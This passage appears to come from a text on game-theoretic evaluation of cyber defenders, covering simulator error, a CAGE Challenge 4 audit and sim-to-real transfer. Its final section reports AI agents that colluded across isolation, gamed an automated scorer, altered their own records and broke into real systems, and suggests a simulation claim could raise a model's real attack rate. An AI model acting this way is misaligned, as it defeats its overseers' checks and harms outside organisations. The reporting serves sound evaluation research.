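If a game is small enough to solve exactly, an evaluator can ask a language model for a mixed strategy and calculate how much a perfect attacker would gain against it. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 270 zero-sum games on networks of 8 to 25 machines. The defender places one honeypot, a decoy that reveals an intruder, and the attacker chooses a route to a valuable target. After a machine leaves the network, the model must give a new probability for each possible honeypot location.

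This is ordinary game theory, because the payoffs come from a formula instead of simulation runs. The formula lets the researchers calculate the best attack exactly, so δ is zero.

They measured the gap between a mixture's worst-case payoff and the defender's equilibrium payoff, which averaged about −364. The table also splits the gap by whether the missing machine had been on one of the attacker's routes.

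| Source of the mixture | Average gap | Machine on a route | Machine on no route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 217 | 433 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 257 | 480 | 128 |
| Equal probabilities | 480 | 451 | 497 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, no fine-tuning | 511 | 531 | 499 |

None of the ten models did better than equal probabilities without fine-tuning, and Gemini came closest. After fine-tuning on solved examples, five of the six open-weight models did better.

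In Sayed and colleagues' results, most of the improvement from fine-tuning came from cases where the old answer would still work. When the missing machine was on a route, so that the defence might need to change, Mistral barely beat equal probabilities and the other five fine-tuned models did worse. The researchers also split the examples by missing machine and not by network, so the training set had about four examples from each network on average. A model could therefore do well by remembering the usual answer for each network. The table supports this explanation more than the researchers' conclusion that fine-tuning taught the models which changes to the network matter.

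Formatting errors also explain part of the gaps. Even the best fine-tuned models gave a valid set of probabilities only 72% of the time, and the researchers scored malformed answers without correcting them. The models took between 1.3 and 20.5 seconds per answer, while the solver they were meant to replace took 0.1 seconds. Sayed and colleagues expect the models to be faster than the solver on larger networks with more honeypots, where exact solutions take far longer, but they haven't tested this.

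## When the simulator misstates the real contest

A company that picks a defender from a payoff table will run it on a real network, where attacks may succeed more or less often than they did in the simulator. More simulation runs bring the table closer to the simulator's exact payoffs, but they can't correct those payoffs if the simulator is wrong.

### Simulator error

Suppose that, for every profile, each player's exact payoff in the simulator is within η of its payoff in the real contest. The argument behind the 2τ theorem doesn't depend on what causes the payoff errors, so these errors change the regret of any profile by at most 2η. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the simulator's true game is therefore an (ε + 2η)-Nash equilibrium of the real contest. The tighter bound from Lanier and colleagues also applies, so an error against one attacker counts only in proportion to that attacker's equilibrium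 weight.

Including sampling error and oracle error, real exploitability is at most *g* + 2τ + δ + 2η. If the final search finds no gain (*g* = 0), τ is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.1, the bound is 0.27. Unlimited simulation runs would lower the bound only to 0.25, by eliminating sampling error.

The condition has to hold for the equilibrium and for every profile that one player could reach by switching strategies. Suppose a company tests its equilibrium pair on a copy of its network and gets a breach rate of 40%, exactly as simulated. Another attacker, with a simulated breach rate of 35% against the same defender, might really succeed 70% of the time. The attacker's regret would then be 30 percentage points, even though the test found no error. In the earlier 21-by-21 table, where each side mixes two strategies, the company would have to test all 80 pairs that determine regret. A strategy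 that the simulator can't represent has no simulated payoff, so η doesn't cover it.

A small scoring error can be enough to change the preferred defender. Suppose a simulator adds up the damage from attacks and charges one point for each machine the defender restores from a clean copy, but a restore really costs the company 0.8 points. These are the average losses against the equilibrium attacker:

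| | Damage | Restores | Simulated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D6** | 70 | 20 | 90 | 86 |
| **D7** | 45 | 50 | 95 | 85 |

D7 is actually one point better than D6, but the simulator puts D6 ahead by five because it overstates D7's loss by ten points and D6's by only four. A million runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. If the simulator overstated both losses by ten, D6 would be the right choice. Choosing D6 by mistake loses the company one point per contest, far less than the limit of 2η = 20.

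### An audit of CAGE Challenge 4

In November 2026, Rice and colleagues published an audit of CAGE Challenge 4 that shows how such errors arise. They tested the benchmark's two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two with publicly released code and trained policies. Each defender played 100 episodes of 500 steps from the same 100 random starts, so the researchers could compare them episode by episode. Scores are negative, and zero would be perfect.

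| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the standard attacker | −187 | −136 |
| Score against a more damaging attacker | −1,116 | −843 |
| Restores per episode, standard attacker | 77.5 | 37.2 |
| Share of loss due to the restore charge, standard attacker | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| Share of loss due to the restore charge, more damaging attacker | 6.6% | 4.9% |

The more damaging attacker has the same actions as the standard one, but it takes control of machines faster, returns more often to those it already controls and spends more time disrupting services. Rice and colleagues set its probabilities by hand, so a trained attacker might do even more damage.

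In an empirical game with these two defenders and two attackers, H-MARL loses less against both attackers, and the second attacker does more damage to both defenders. The equilibrium is therefore H-MARL against the second attacker. H-MARL is also the better defender on the benchmark, but its expected loss here is 843 points instead of 136. The benchmark understates the loss because it omits an attacker strategy, not because its payoffs are wrong. Adding more attackers doesn't necessarily fix this. KEEP lost only 129 points on average against eight other scripted attackers, less than against the standard one.

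The restore charge, by contrast, affects the payoffs. The simulator deducts one point for every restore, a rule missing from the benchmark's published reward tables. A comment in the code describes the deduction as a penalty for downtime. That may be reasonable, but the right amount depends on how much downtime costs a particular company. The charge accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. Without it they would be about 11 points apart, which is less than the difference of up to 15 points between two tests of the identical KEEP policy.

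Penalizing each restore would also train new defenders to restore fewer machines, whether or not that suits the company. If the evaluator made the game zero-sum, the attacker would gain a point for each restore and could learn to provoke unnecessary restores instead of breaking in.

The audit also gives a lower bound on η. A restore takes five steps, and the simulator silently ignores anything else the defender requests in the meantime. If the ignored request was another restore, the simulator still deducts a point. Both reference defenders check whether they are busy before acting. Switching off H-MARL's check lowered its score from −136 to −282, although it carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. An empirical game would treat the two versions as defenders of very different quality. If both versions would earn the same payoff on a real network, the simulator's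 payoff for at least one of them is wrong by at least 73 points, half the difference between their scores.

KEEP draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, and Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variance in its results between episodes to these draws. They attribute the rest to differences between the random starts, so testing every defender on the same starts, or adjusting for how hard each start is, could remove only about a ninth of the variance.

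This is ordinary sampling error, so more runs reduce it. With 100 episodes, KEEP's average has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the official leaderboard. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 4,000 episodes against the standard attacker and 105,000 against the more damaging one. The evaluator also has to record how the policy picks its actions. When KEEP always took its most probable action, it scored −552 instead of −187, so the two versions need separate rows in the table.

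The audit's results apply only to CAGE Challenge 4, but the earlier CAGE Challenge 2 also had faults. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, found that it reliably penalised only certain kinds of exploit and sometimes failed to show the defender an intrusion. A defender trained there has little reason to stop the other kinds of exploit. Emerson and colleagues also wrote a faster version of the simulator and ran six attacker-defender pairs in both versions, and the scores matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two programs define the same game, but it doesn't show that the game resembles a real network.

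### Attackers with unknown aims and abilities

Even a bug-free simulator needs assumptions about what attackers want and can do. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) reviews 80 papers and concludes that most leave out uncertainty about these assumptions. The usual model has one known set of players, one known set of actions and one known payoff function per player. That may be acceptable when an equilibrium is used to predict how people will eventually behave. But a company that wants to use its own strategy from an equilibrium has to compute it first, which requires knowing the attacker's options and preferences. As far as Collins, Xu and Brown know, companies rarely use these models.

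One game in the review shows how much can depend on the attacker's preferences. In it, a company decides whether to raise an alarm, and an attacker decides whether to attack. Each cell gives the company's payoff and then the attacker's.

| | Attack | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **No alarm** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |

In equilibrium, the company raises the alarm five-sixths of the time, which makes attacking worth zero on average, and the company's average loss is 1. Now suppose the company is wrong only about the attacker's payoff, believing that an undetected attack is worth just 2 to the attacker. It would raise the alarm two-thirds of the time. The real attacker would then gain 1 on average from attacking, so it would always attack, and the company's average loss would rise to 2.33.

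Empirical game-theoretic analysis addresses part of the criticism, since training can find attacks that nobody listed. But the search is limited to the simulator's actions, and the evaluator still chooses the weights in the attacker's payoff. The defender's options can also be too narrow. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE Challenges, lacks some actions available to human defenders.

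The standard way to handle uncertainty about the attacker is a Bayesian game, such as CyGym's game with secret exploits, in which the defender knows how likely each type of attacker is but not which type it faces. In the alarm game, suppose some attackers value an undetected attack at 5 and the rest at 2. If the first group makes up more than 20% of attackers, the company should still raise the alarm five-sixths of the time. If the share is below 20%, the equilibrium rate is two-thirds. The company no longer has to know which type of attacker it faces, but it still has to know whether the first group's share is above or below 20%.

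Collins and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. Most of the Bayesian models they reviewed allow just two possible payoff functions, or describe the attacker by a single number for its strength. In the models where the company learns about the attacker over time, it must observe the attacker's past actions, which a stealthy attacker hides.

An evaluator can also include several types of attacker and compare worst cases without assigning probabilities to the types. This may not protect against types left out of the table. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) trained defenders for CAGE Challenge 2 against an attacker that knew the network and one that had to explore it. Their best entry came second in the competition. All their defenders did worse on networks they hadn't seen. The defenders also did worse overall against a new attacker, even though it was less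 efficient than the ones they had trained against.

### Tests outside the original simulator

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into two parts: how closely the environment reproduces real machines, users and attackers, and how well it models the defender's task. Emulation, which runs real software on virtual machines, narrows the first part, but it wouldn't correct a badly chosen penalty for restoring a machine, which belongs to the second.

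In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on an emulated network of 37 machines. An automated attacker had two hours while simulated employees worked, and the defender could shut down or isolate machines. One trained defender and a hand-written rule both stopped the attacker from reaching its goal, but the rule had consistently higher total costs because it reacted to every alert and so caused a lot of downtime. Five human operators had the lowest costs because they handled false alarms better.

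This is encouraging evidence that a policy can be useful outside its simulator, but estimating η would require comparing simulated and emulated payoffs pair by pair. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator used for training, says there is little precedent for comparing the simulator's predictions with an emulated network. At two hours per contest, running each of 80 pairs 100 times would also take 16,000 hours, or nearly two years on one copy of the network.

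Other transfers have gone less well. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which the success rate was as low as 66% when policies moved from simulation to emulation. Its "operational network" is emulated too, with no real attackers or users. Rice and colleagues know of no defender trained by reinforcement learning that responds to attacks on a production network, so evidence of transfer from emulated networks to real ones is still missing.

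Moving a policy between simulators is an easier test to run. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacker in Cyberwheel and ran it in a second simulator, NetSecGame, without retraining. Because the simulators represent networks differently, they had to translate the attacker's observations and actions. They tested a hand-written translation both alone and with a neural network that made the two simulators' observations more similar.

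| Translation | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Hand-written plus neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

Saika and colleagues emphasise that the neural network reduced the gap between simulators from 51.7 to 15.3 points. The gap shrank because the neural network made the attacker worse in Cyberwheel, not better in NetSecGame. In a third simulator, though, the neural network raised the win rate from 0% to 100% over 20 episodes.

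An evaluator who had seen only the 99.1% figure would have greatly overestimated how well this attacker does elsewhere. The drop to 47.4% is not an estimate of η, though, because NetSecGame's task is harder and the translation may lose information. A defender that looks safe because a transferred attacker fails should therefore also be tested against an attacker trained in the new simulator.

### Agents that act outside the modelled game

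A language-model agent that can run its own commands may find actions the evaluator never meant to allow. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

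Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some also altered records of their own actions, and METR found such alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This figure is approximate because METR's staff had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

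An empirical game built from such runs would have the wrong strategy set. When a task is impossible, every permitted strategy earns zero, so tampering with the scorer is a better response if it has any chance of working. The payoff table has no row for tampering, so the regret calculated from it would be zero. The game would also have the wrong players, since agents that share information and take risks for one another behave more like one large attacker than many separate ones. Because their runs aren't independent, Hoeffding's inequality and the bootstrap would give margins of error that are too narrow.

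The payoffs also become unreliable when an agent changes its score or its records, because the table then measures how well the agent tampered rather than what its attack would be worth on a real network. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping scores and logs on systems the agents can't reach.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a task. Unlike the OpenAI agents, the Claude models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases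 as serious.

These cases show that simulated payoffs can omit real harm. The machines belonged to other organisations, but the evaluator believed they were simulated. The payoffs therefore counted breaking into them as a success for the attacker and included no loss to anyone outside the game.

A model's behaviour may also depend on whether it thinks the contest is real. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of that incident with edited evidence, the model stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of the scenario, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after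 correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

For an empirical game, this could make η large. Suppose an attacking model breaches a simulated network in 60% of runs but stops whenever it recognises a real company's systems. Its real breach rate is zero, so η is at least 0.6, and more simulated runs would not reveal the difference. A criminal might raise the real rate by telling the model that the target is a simulation. The prompts with and without this claim are separate strategies, and the evaluator would need to test both under conditions that look real.

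The evaluator also has to decide how to count runs in which an agent broke the rules. Suppose that in 100 runs, 30 attackers breach the network as intended, 20 get the target data through a flaw in the test equipment, and 50 fail. The breach rate is 30% if the 20 count as failures, 37.5% if they are discarded, and 50% if they count as successes. If the real network has the same flaw, 50% is the right figure. If it doesn't, the rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, because those 20 attackers might have succeeded by other means. The evaluator should therefore check whether the real network has the flaw before discarding the 20 successes. If it doesn't, fixing the test equipment and repeating the runs would show how often attackers succeed without the flaw.
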